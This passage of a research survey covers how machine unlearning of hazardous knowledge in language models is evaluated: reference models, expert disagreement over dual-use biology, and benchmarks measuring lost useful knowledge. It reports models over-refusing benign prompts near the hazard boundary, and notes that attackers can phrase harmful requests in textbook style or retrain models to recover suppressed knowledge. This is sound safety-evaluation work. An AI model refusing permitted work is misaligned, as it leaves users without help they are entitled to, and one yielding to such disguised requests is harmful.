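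Subtracting the retrained model's AUC from the unlearned model's gives a positive number if the method removed too little and a negative number if it removed too much. Suppose the retrained model's AUC is 0.50. If the unlearned model's is 0.70, the forgotten texts still score as more familiar than texts the model was never trained on. If it is 0.30, they score as less familiar, and an attacker could use that to work out what was deleted. The absolute difference is 0.20 in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

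Triantafillou and colleagues explain that membership attacks are the wrong test for a dangerous capability, because a model might no longer recognise the documents in the forget set but still know the subject from other documents. A signed difference still applies to capabilities, though, and Roland and colleagues show what it adds in a smaller experiment. They trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories and treated four story topics as the ones to control.

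| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after brief retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (the reference) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The figures are compute ratios. FT-LoRA trains a model on general text and then adds a small set of weights for each topic. MaxEnt, a true unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted text.

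FT-LoRA has the lowest scores on the removed topics, so it would rank first on forgetting alone. But it scores 0.09 below the filtered models on those topics and 0.12 below them on general stories, so it seems to have weakened the whole model. MaxEnt scores 0.06 above the filtered models on the removed topics, which is within its margin of error. After brief retraining, the gap grows to 0.11, well outside the margin, so most of the topic was apparently still in the model.

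Testers could also subtract the reference model's score on each capability item from the unlearned model's. They should count the positive and negative differences separately, because a model that is 20 points too high on half the items and 20 points too low on the rest would have an average difference of zero.

### How much two retrained models differ

Small differences between an unlearned model and a reference model may mean nothing, because retraining the same model twice gives different results. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) measured this variation and then ran its reference models through the tests it had designed for unlearned models.

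They used nine small open models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion weights, and ran each with five random seeds, which made 45 combinations they call cells. In each cell they taught the model eight made-up facts, four to forget later and four to keep. The reference model went through the same training without the four facts to forget. They then produced 820 unlearned models with several methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, at various strengths.

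Yang and Yeung score each fact by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, measured in nats. A difference of one nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. They retrained the reference model three times in one cell from each family and compared the scores for each fact. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 nats in the steadiest family to 2.92 in the noisiest, with a median of 0.93. Two equally valid reference models can therefore differ in the probability they give to an answer by a factor of about 2.5 in the median family and about 18 in the noisiest. These estimates are rough because they rest on only three retrainings per family.

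They had originally planned to certify an unlearned model if it passed three fixed tests:

- It must not show signs of remembering the forgotten facts in new phrasings.
- Its score on the facts to keep must be within 0.5 nats of perfect.
- After the researchers teach it the forgotten facts again, its predictions on other material must return to within 0.5 nats of the original model's.

The reference models passed all three tests in only one of the 45 cells. They passed the first test in 43 cells, the second in 11 and the third in 7. The original model, which had learned the facts to keep and never unlearned anything, passed the second test in just four cells. Its typical score on those facts was 1.2 nats, so the limit of 0.5 was stricter than the training could achieve. It also failed the third test in 31 cells, because teaching it the same facts again changed its other predictions. Only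 three of the 820 unlearned models passed all three tests. If Yang and Yeung hadn't tested the reference models, this result would have seemed to show that the unlearning methods had failed.

Anyone who measures false removal and false retention against a reference model could make the same check by training a second reference model and scoring it against the first as if it were an unlearned model. They could then treat the resulting error rates as the lowest any method could be expected to reach.

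### Matching the reference on the wrong questions

Yang and Yeung also examined a common way of comparing an unlearned model with its reference, by measuring how much their predictions differ on the phrasings used in training. Models that did well by this measure often retained the facts they were supposed to forget. On new phrasings, they assigned the answers about 17 times as much probability as a model that had never learned the facts would (a gap of 2.82 nats).

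This happened because gradient ascent, NPO and a similar method mostly suppressed the exact wordings used in training. Between 77% and 87% of the models they produced failed the test with new phrasings. Methods that edited the weights more directly also removed the facts in other wordings, but did more damage to facts the models should have kept. Using a reference model therefore doesn't make up for testing with a narrow set of questions.

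The test with new phrasings compares how much a model's scores have moved on the forgotten facts and on made-up facts it never learned. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranking between them, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Each cell had up to 20 unlearned models, and correcting for multiple tests required a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, so the test could not have rejected any model, however much it remembered. Yang and Yeung therefore used 16 made-up facts, which lowered the minimum to about 0.0002, and the test then rejected 498 of the 820 models.

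Passing was still weak evidence of unlearning, because only 28% of the 322 models that passed were within 0.93 nats of the level for facts they had never learned. Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with ones based on the reference model's own scores and the retraining noise in each family. Under these rules, 38 models passed, in 15 of the 45 cells, but 29 of them came from the family with the noisiest retraining, where the limits were loosest. When Yang and Yeung applied the tightest limit to every family, only four models passed.

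In the 15 cells, the models that the new rules selected were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on the forgotten facts, compared with 5.17 for those that scored best on the common measure. As Yang and Yeung say, this isn't a fair comparison, because the new rules select partly on that distance. But an average distance of 5.17 nats is still a serious failure of the common measure.

Even under the new rules, a model could pass without forgetting anything. Yang and Yeung took the original model and only lowered the scores it gave to the words in the answers it was meant to forget. In 12 of the 45 cells, this model passed every test that relied on its answers alone. A model can match the reference's behaviour by suppressing what it knows, so the comparison also has to include how it responds to further training.

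### Doing without a retrained model

Because retraining is expensive, Yang and Yeung asked when testers could replace the reference model with facts that the model never learned. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a test can reliably pick an adequately unlearned model without the reference only if the available evidence determines how well the reference would score on the forgotten facts. Otherwise, two situations might look identical to the tester although the reference would score differently in each. Any fixed rule would make the same choice in both and be wrong in at least one.

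Made-up facts meet this condition when nothing else in the training data hints at them, but TOFU's do not. A model retrained without TOFU's forget set still predicted the answers fairly well, at about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 nats for new questions of the same kind. Apparently it could infer much of the answers from the style of the remaining data. All 16 unlearned models failed in every run when judged against the new questions, but a model that perfectly matched the retrained one would have failed too.

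Dangerous biology is probably more like TOFU than like made-up facts, because textbooks and harmless papers cover much of the same material. If so, the model's performance on questions about an unrelated pathogen it has never read about would be too strict a standard, and would push developers to remove ordinary biology along with the hazard.

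## Deciding which capabilities are needed

Counting false removals or false retentions requires first deciding what a model's users need. People who debloat software, removing code its users don't need, also find this decision hard, even though most programs come with a manual that lists their features.

### Bloat for everyone and bloat for some

Brown and colleagues divide unneeded code into two kinds. Type I bloat is code that no intended user needs, usually library code that loads with a program but never runs. Type II bloat is code that some users need and others don't, such as the code behind mkdir's -p option. The user only has to name the program for a tool to find Type I bloat, because the tool can work out which library functions the program might call, but Type II bloat requires the user to write a specification.

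Writing a specification takes time and skill. Brown and colleagues estimate that it takes under an hour for most tools that need only the command line used in deployment. For tools that learn from test cases, it can take several hours, because the tests must cover edge cases, security checks and error handling. Chisel, for example, needs a script that compiles the program, runs it on inputs for wanted and unwanted features, and checks every output. *CARVE* (2019), which proposes a simpler method, describes existing tools as "outside the reach of the typical user".

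Users also leave things out when they list the features they need. Few would think to include a correct error reply, for example. A server that has lost a feature should still tell other computers that the feature is unavailable, in the form their shared protocol requires. According to *CARVE*, servers debloated with a tool called TOSS can't do this because TOSS removes the code that sends the reply.

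Dangerous capabilities mostly resemble Type II bloat, since somebody has a legitimate use for nearly all of them. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sorted 542 biology prompts into three tiers of risk to test what models refuse. The top tier covers topics such as how to obtain live samples of high-risk pathogens. They recommend removing this material from training data altogether, but even here they make an exception for researchers who need to check that the removal worked.

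### Where a hazard stops

Yoon and colleagues consider a developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs. The developer could remove only step-by-step instructions, or also much of the chemistry behind them. It is similarly unclear how much to remove when the target is a fact or a person. A model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France might still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of their adaptations.

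Knowledge has no stopping point like the one in mkdir, where removal stopped when it reached code that the -m option still used. The chemistry of oxidisers is useful for making both explosives and bleach, and nothing in a model's training data marks how much of it counts as dangerous. Some researchers decide what else to remove by using knowledge graphs, which record how facts relate to each other. But Yoon and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose how far through the graph the removal should spread. They conclude that a goal like this is a policy about what a model should do, and that it will differ between applications.

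### How far experts agree

Governments have had to draw similar lines for laboratory research. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) describes a 2024 US policy that defined "dual use research of concern" as life-science research whose results people could foreseeably misuse, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat to health, farming, the environment or national security. The policy lists pathogens, toxins and experimental outcomes that make a review compulsory. Under the policy, research outside the lists can also be of concern, but reviewers have only the general definition to judge it by.

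Greene and colleagues tested how reviewers judge this unlisted kind of research. They recruited 18 people with experience of such reviews and 49 synthetic biology students. The projects they assessed came from iGEM, an international student competition. One team had engineered a fungus to get past cockroaches' immune defences, and another had engineered bacteria to make the psychedelic drug psilocybin. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each of four projects, using a form adapted from government guidance. They rated the risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight precautions, ranging from extra training to stopping the project.

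The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did, and on two of the projects they covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts picked at random agreed on about 60% of the precautions for the same project, which is hardly better than chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or 30%, and two people who each endorsed a random 30% would agree 58% of the time. A rough calculation for this reference puts kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, at about 0.05, compared with an average of 0.93 for the debloating annotators. When asked what share of current synthetic biology research could be of concern, the experts gave answers from 3% to 100%.

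These figures probably overstate how much experts disagree in general. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. The reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the project teams, whereas real review panels discuss their cases. The reviewers also judged whole projects, and might agree more about a specific question put to a model. The study is still good evidence about borderline cases, and a false removal rate depends heavily on those cases.

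Some disagreements come from unclear instructions. The students rated the psilocybin project's risk at 3.5 on average, while the experts' average was 1.8. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed on whether making illegal drugs counts as "dual use". One sentence in the instructions could settle that. Other disagreements would remain even with better instructions, because people also differ in how much risk they will accept.

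Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge provide less information about agreement between experts. At least two experts checked every WMDP question, but Li and colleagues do not appear to have published how often the experts agreed. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the BioTIER prompts, which went through three rounds of review and needed consensus to be included. Because every included prompt had consensus, the final set can't show how often reviewers disagreed during the process. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers involve subjective judgement.

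Labels for training data are even harder to check because there is so much of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filters on a labelled sample but did not measure their accuracy on the actual training data, since labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Their strong and weak filters often disagreed about documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so the weak filter's classifier often reversed the result from the list of technical terms. One of the filtered documents they examined was an exercise in summarising a text about the Ebola epidemic.

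A filter's strictness can matter more than its accuracy. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a keyword filter with three levels of strictness, tested on CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research papers. The most lenient level removed 0.46% of the records, the middle level 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%. Reference models trained on the records left by the most lenient and strictest levels would be very different from each other.

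### A specification for each deployment

Evaluators can make "needed" definite by defining it separately for each group of users. BioTIER's middle tier contains 149 prompts about topics such as general methods for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models refuse these prompts from the public but answer them for verified scientists. BioTIER therefore has 398 dangerous prompts and 144 needed ones for a public chatbot, but 249 dangerous and 293 needed for a laboratory's model. The same unlearned model would have a separate pair of error rates for each group, which would be easier to interpret than a single average.

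Serving both groups would normally take two models. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose a single model whose abilities the operator can turn down for each request. They take the idea from least privilege, a rule in computer security that gives each user only the access a task requires. Their method replaces some of the model's weight matrices W with a product of two smaller matrices, B and A, and uses only part of each:

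W(g) = B_g A_g

Here B_g is the first g columns of B, and A_g is the first g rows of A. At the highest g, the model behaves about as it did before. Lower values of g leave fewer computations available to it. One part of the system collects information about a request, another chooses g, and a third applies it. The aim is to use the lowest average g that still reaches a chosen level of performance.

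In a small model with about half a billion weights, Rauba and colleagues found settings that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. Low settings also made information harder to recover from the model's internal activations, which suggests the method does more than make the model refuse. But raising g restores everything, so the method offers no protection once somebody else has the weights. Rauba and colleagues also warn that clever prompts or further training might bring back suppressed abilities, and that operators could use the same control for censorship or discriminatory tiers of access.

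Turning down all of chemistry is also much cruder than separating -m from -p. A pharmacist and a poisoner both need chemistry, so the operator has to tell them apart before choosing a setting. Marshall and colleagues list difficulties in verifying users, including shared passwords and the fact that proof of identity doesn't prove intent. A specification for each deployment makes scoring clearer, but it means making some of the hard judgements about users instead of items.

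Narrow models take this approach further. Michaud and colleagues cut a Llama model down to Python, so the specification is a single skill, but it is still unclear what that skill includes. A programmer who analyses virus genomes in Python needs some virology, and someone has to decide whether that counts as part of the skill. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar difficulty with building training data from a list of wanted capabilities, which is that nobody can list them all.

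### Labels that depend on the use

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris distinguish between harmful and benign uses of a concept instead of between subjects or users. They started with an existing collection of harmful prompts and GPT-3.5's answers to them. GPT-5 then identified the general concept behind each prompt, such as cybersecurity or disinformation, and wrote a benign question and answer about the same concept. One pair matches a request for a script to steal user data with a question about how to protect such data. The benchmark has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts.

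Two graduate students checked samples of this work. They agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on whether a concept had both harmful and beneficial uses, and 0.88 on whether the benign counterpart was acceptable. That is close to the agreement on code, but the students were answering narrower questions than whether a model's users need a capability. Kale and Harris discarded examples that remained unclear after discussion and excluded inherently malicious activities such as bioterrorism. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the borderline cases and the most serious hazards.

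Clear criteria also helped when another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness or helpfulness. At first its scores agreed poorly with the students' (kappa 0.44), apparently because it compared answers with the examples in its instructions. After Kale and Harris replaced the examples with explicit criteria, kappa rose to 0.72 on a new sample.

To test unlearning, they trained models on both halves of the pairs, then tried to remove the harmful half. Their main measure, separation, is the average helpfulness of answers to benign questions minus the average harmfulness of answers to harmful ones. The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

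| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained on the benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

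(SimNPO is a simpler relative of NPO. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a version of itself that gives less probability to the unwanted words.)

RMU did best of the four unlearning methods but reached only half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful half. Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers along with most of the useful ones. The model trained to refuse also beat every unlearning method, though it had the advantage of never having learned the harmful answers. Small differences in the table may mean little, because the paper describes the results in one place as averages of three runs and in another as single runs.

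How well the two uses of a concept were separated depended more on the model than on the unlearning method. On a small Qwen model, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods, but on the Llama model it was among the three worst for all four. A developer therefore can't assume that a separation found in one model will hold in another.

A benchmark that labels questions by use instead of subject can count both removing too much chemistry and keeping harmful chemistry as failures. However, it may measure how a request sounds. Kale and Harris note that the benign questions lean towards defence and education, and that the benign and harmful questions were written by different AI models with different styles. A model might learn to tell them apart by tone, in which case an attacker could get the harmful answer by asking in the style of a textbook.

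### Keeping the disagreements

Kale and Harris discarded unclear examples, and Marshall and colleagues required consensus. Both decisions make a test cleaner, but they can also remove the capabilities that are hardest to judge. Errors seem to concentrate there. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, correctly refused 96.4% of the prompts in the upper two tiers but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. The benign prompts it refused were mostly on topics close to the boundary. (These tests measure refusals, not what the models know.)

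Alternatively, several people could label each item and put the ones they disagree on in a separate class. This requires more raters than benchmarks usually have. Greene and colleagues found that two of eight experts would have stopped a project that used insects to spread protective viruses among crops. If a quarter of all experts hold such a view, a panel of five has a 24% chance of including no one who holds it. If one in eight does, as with the psilocybin project, the chance is 51%. Reducing the chance below 5% would take 11 people in the first case and 23 in the second.

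Raters should also give their reasons. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers make their own judgements before any discussion, and that review forms include questions about which harm they expect and how it would happen. Evaluators could then settle disagreements that come from a missing fact or an unclear instruction. The remaining disagreements would mostly be about how much risk is acceptable, and these belong in the contested class.

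### One model under two boundaries

Evaluators can then calculate the two error rates twice, once with a strict boundary that counts every contested item as dangerous and once with a lenient boundary that counts them all as needed. In this invented example, the original model passes 500 biology items, which a panel has sorted into three classes.

| Class | Items the original model passes | Items the unlearned model still passes |
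|---|---|---|
| Clearly needed | 300 | 285 |
| Contested | 100 | 40 |
| Clearly dangerous | 100 | 10 |

The unlearned model stays the same in both columns of the next table.

| | Strict boundary | Lenient boundary |
|---|---|---|
| False removal | 15 of 300 (5%) | 75 of 400 (19%) |
| False retention | 50 of 200 (25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Debloating F1 | 84 | 85 |

The method seems to have preserved useful knowledge under the strict boundary but left a quarter of the hazard. Under the lenient boundary, it seems to have removed most of the hazard but damaged almost a fifth of what users need. The combined score is almost the same under both boundaries, so a reader who saw only that score would not know that the choice of boundary mattered.

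The choice of boundary can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose another model gives the same results on the clear items but still passes 80 of the contested ones. Its false retention rate under the strict boundary is 45%, much worse than the first model's 25%, but its false removal rate under the lenient boundary is 9%, much better than the first model's 19%. A developer who chose the boundary after seeing the results could make either model look better, so evaluators should settle the labels before testing.

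Other boundaries can give rates outside the range between these two. If someone judged that the only dangerous contested items were the 40 that survived unlearning, the false retention rate would be 50 out of 140, or 36%. But it would be odd for anyone's judgement of danger to match one model's failures so exactly, and the strict and lenient figures cover the more natural ways to draw the line. The contested items hardly matter when the two figures are close, but when the gap is wide, people need to settle what the model is for before they argue about which method is best.

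### Policy choice or common standard

The evidence from expert reviewers supports the view that capability limits are policy choices. Reviewers with similar training read the same descriptions and reached different conclusions, and more biological knowledge can't settle how much risk to accept. Yoon and colleagues reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model, but they still consider such policies worthwhile. They would accept a qualified name such as "behaviour unlearning" if researchers used it consistently and stated what it guaranteed.

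Siddiqui and colleagues argue for limits that hold whatever the context, such as a ban on detailed practical guidance for making human pathogens more lethal. Attackers already disguise harmful requests as educational ones, and they could exploit a rule that depends on context. Siddiqui and colleagues admit that dual-use knowledge makes such limits hard to define, since vaccine developers need virology too.

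Marshall and colleagues want developers to share a definition of dangerous content, because one developer's strict boundary does little to stop someone who can put the same question to a comparable model elsewhere. The most permissive model in their tests answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public. The researchers also caution that a shared definition could give every model the same blind spot.

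An absolute limit or a shared definition would still be a policy, because someone has to choose what it covers. But it would make the scoring repeatable, just as "keep -m, drop -p" let two annotators produce nearly the same program. Greene and colleagues describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a similar problem by assuming a level of risk so low that virtually everyone would accept it, then requiring whatever precautions are needed to stay below it. They doubt this would be as easy for dual-use biology, where the risk depends on the plans of people who want to cause harm.

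A common standard for dangerous capabilities would also have to be partly secret, because a complete list would help the people it is meant to stop. By contrast, anyone can read the specification for the mkdir command and dispute it. Marshall and colleagues give their prompts only to people with a legitimate reason to evaluate models, and they don't name the topic on which most of the 52 models failed completely. Outsiders can read the general description of each tier, but they have to trust the reviewers' placement of individual questions.

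## Measuring useful capability that unlearning destroys

Even when people agree on which capabilities users need, an evaluator has to find out which of them an unlearned model has lost. The usual evidence that a model has kept them is a steady MMLU score.

That score, like a passing test suite in debloating, can leave damage undetected. Few of the exam's 14,042 questions concern microbiology or computer security, the fields closest to what unlearning removes, so the score can miss most of the damage there.

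### Harmless questions close to the hazard

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) measured this loss with "boundary questions", which are harmless but cover topics close to a hazard. GPT-5.2 sorted WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 topics per field, then wrote four safe multiple-choice questions on each topic, or 100 per field. The researchers tested two small models before and after unlearning, using five methods. The table gives the biology results for one of the models, Zephyr-7B.

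| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU, school and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 59% | 72% | 98% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 69% | 47% |
| ELM | 27% | 53% | 46% | 28% |
| NPO | 25% | 42% | 37% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 47% | 60% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 31% | 53% | 58% | 36% |

(ELM trains a model to avoid words that would mark it as an expert on the topic. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step so that it doesn't conflict with a small sample of retain data.)

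RMU lowered the model's score by one point on MMLU, three points on MMLU's biology questions and 51 points on the boundary questions. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about 70% of its above-chance score on the boundary questions.

MMLU scores fall when the damage is severe. NPO lowered the score by 16 points here, and RMU lowered that of the other model, Llama-3-8B, from 60% to 23% when the target was cybersecurity. A large drop is therefore a reliable sign of damage, but a steady score is only weak evidence that useful capability survived.

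The boundary questions have weaknesses too. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only AI models checked the biology set. The biology questions are also probably easier than the "expert-level" label suggests. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B answered all 100 correctly, but only 75% of MMLU's school and college biology questions. The wording may give some answers away, so part of the loss could be in the model's ability to spot clues. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score of 47% is about 10 points, far less than the 51-point drop.

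Broad benchmarks are even less informative when researchers also use them to guide the unlearning. When Diamant and colleagues trained their own models, they chose settings that reduced the WMDP score with the least loss on MMLU. Debloaters have the same problem when researchers use similar tests to guide the debloating and to evaluate the result.

### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage that standard benchmarks miss. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

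- It is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

This is close to a false removal, but it counts even if nobody needs the answer. For example, one of the holes they found was a question about the best way to catch a butterfly, which most deployments don't need a model to answer.

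The last condition also leaves out some real false removals. The research papers in WMDP's biology forget set contain a lot of harmless science. If a paper defines COVID-19, a question about what COVID-19 is doesn't count as a hole, although many users would need the answer. This condition, together with a check for badly formed questions, cut one set of 1,000 questions to 105.

Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on randomly mismatched answers. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on retain data. They used these three methods to make a Mistral model forget 50 harmful texts about subjects such as drugs and weapons. For the fourth method, RMU, they used the version of Zephyr that the WMDP team had released.

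One of the two tests for holes covered "adjacent" knowledge. An AI model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Filtering left 161 questions for the Mistral models and 105 for RMU. Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer.

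| Method | MMLU, before and after | Average adjacent score, before and after | Adjacent answers scoring 1 | Latent answers scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5%, 51.2% | 7.3, 3.5 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 53.5%, 51.6% | 7.3, 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 53.5%, 53.6% | 7.3, 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.8, 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% |

None of the original models' adjacent answers scored 1, so the adjacent results are similar to a false removal rate for harmless questions near the hazard, with a very lenient pass mark. By that measure, GAKL lost 75.2% of these answers, the worst result of the four, while its MMLU score fell by only two points.

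"Latent" knowledge covers a much wider range of subjects. Ko and colleagues trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet a goal. A valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish earned the highest reward, and questions unlike earlier ones earned a bonus. They kept only the questions with the highest reward, then removed invalid questions and near-duplicates.

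For RMU this left 75 questions, and 74 of the answers (98.7%) scored 1. That figure measures how well the search worked, not how much knowledge the model lost. If RMU had damaged only 1% of what the model knew, a good enough search could still have returned 75 questions the model couldn't answer. Like differential fuzzing, the search can find faults but can't estimate how common they are.

The search gives some idea of which subjects the faults affect. The questions that models failed after unlearning with RMU were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research. With the other three methods, the failed questions covered food, history, entertainment and mythology, although the forget set was about harmful substances and weapons.

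Some standard benchmarks did detect part of the damage. LLMU lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 6.7 to 5.1, and GAKL lowered it to 5.5. But both methods raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ko and colleagues think this is because the retain data included TruthfulQA, so the models had in effect trained on the test.

Much of the damage came late in training. After 600 steps of LLMU, 4% of the model's answers to the forget set were still harmful, and only 0.6% of its adjacent answers scored 1. After 740 steps, no answers to the forget set were harmful, but 38.5% of the adjacent answers scored 1. A developer who kept training to remove the last 4% would have lost more than a third of the nearby knowledge. Stopping earlier would have avoided only some of the damage, because the search still found many holes at step 600.

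The exact figures may not hold for other runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, updating all the model's weights instead of a small added set. The adjacent score fell from 7.3 to 5.2 on average, but the damage varied greatly, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

### Trying to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training the LLMU model on the questions they had found. Ordinary training raised its average adjacent score to 7.5, slightly above the original model's, but 10% of its answers to the forget set became harmful again. Training it to match the original model's predictions on the same questions made 90% of its forget-set answers harmful. The questions were benign, so the harmful knowledge had probably survived in the weights.

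New searches also found new gaps in useful capability. The average score on the new questions was 1.5 after ordinary training and 2.3 after training to match the original model's predictions.

They also tried adding the holes to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent answers scoring 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. These figures don't show a clear trend, because repeated runs of the same method can differ by similar amounts. Even on 600 latent questions included in the retain set, the average score rose only from 1.1 to 2.2.

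A repaired model therefore needs new test questions, because the repair set can only show whether the known gaps in useful capability have closed, and the repair may have opened others.

### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how damage changes with distance from the target, which adjacent and latent questions don't show. They took Wikipedia passages on ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They removed each set from a fresh copy of a model and tested the result at three distances: the forget set itself, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics.

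The study tested three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL) on two models. It measured damage mainly by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In all six combinations of model and method, average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other text about the same topic, and smallest on text about other topics.

They checked whether this affected answers by writing multiple-choice questions about the passages, but only for gradient ascent on a Llama model.

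| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of before | Accuracy before | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.0 | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.5 | 57.9% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.3 | 59.0% | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell by only nine points when perplexity rose fivefold, so perplexity is a poor measure of how many questions a model can no longer answer correctly.

The model lost nearly as much accuracy on unrelated topics as on the same topic. If each of the ten topics contained equally many facts, about 88% of the answers lost outside the forget set would be on unrelated topics. Boundary questions show where the damage is most concentrated, but broad benchmarks are still useful because small losses everywhere else can add up to more. Gradient ascent may exaggerate this spread, because Su and colleagues ran it without retain data to preserve the model's other knowledge.

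They also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. For each pair of forget set and test set, they calculated

ρ = log(perplexity multiple on the test set) / log(perplexity multiple on the forget set)

A value of 0 means unlearning did not damage performance on the test set, and 1 means it damaged performance there as much as on the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics.

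Su and colleagues predicted ρ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance in meaning between the two sets, which was the strongest single predictor. On a topic left out of training, the best of three statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ, depending on the method and the language model.

It is less clear how well the predictions rank the risks. For UNDIAL, the paper gives a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same kind of test (1 would be a perfect ranking). The experiments used ordinary Wikipedia topics rather than hazards, and didn't include RMU. Even a rough ranking could help evaluators decide where to write more needed items.

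### Lost knowledge, trigger words and refusals

A model can fail a benign question because it has lost the knowledge, because a word in the question disrupts its response, or because it refuses. All three leave the user without an answer, so all three should count towards the false removal rate. Evaluators should still report them separately, because rephrasing the question can sometimes avoid the disruptive word but can't restore knowledge the model has lost.

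The clearest evidence of trigger words comes from questions unrelated to the hazard. For the BLUR benchmark, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with a term from the forget set. In one algebra question, they changed a wrong answer of "2" to "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The questions and right answers stayed the same, but the accuracy of an RMU model fell from 61% to 50%, evidently because of the inserted terms rather than lost knowledge. Accuracy changed by less than two points for models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB.

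In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure in a written answer. An RMU model correctly answered "chlorophyll" when they asked which pigment makes plants green, but it produced gibberish when they put a short preface containing terms such as "biosecurity" before the question.

They also measured how often this happens. In one test they inserted hazard-related text into MMLU questions, and in another they put a WMDP question before each MMLU question. They scored only the answer to the MMLU question. These are the results for Zephyr, averaged over ten runs.

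| Version | Ordinary MMLU | Hazard-related text inserted | WMDP question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |

(RMU-LAT adds training against attacks on the model's internal activations.)

When a WMDP question came first, RMU kept only about 15% of the original model's above-chance score, while RA², which Ling and colleagues propose, kept about 56%. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text in a random direction. RA² instead pulls them towards nearby activations from ordinary text, so that later layers can still process them.

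Ling and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the direction of the pull and leaving the rest of the method alone. The usual scores hardly changed, with WMDP biology going from 29.3% to 29.5% and MMLU from 56.6% to 57.1%. But accuracy on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question fell from 43% to 24%, a loss that the usual scores don't show.

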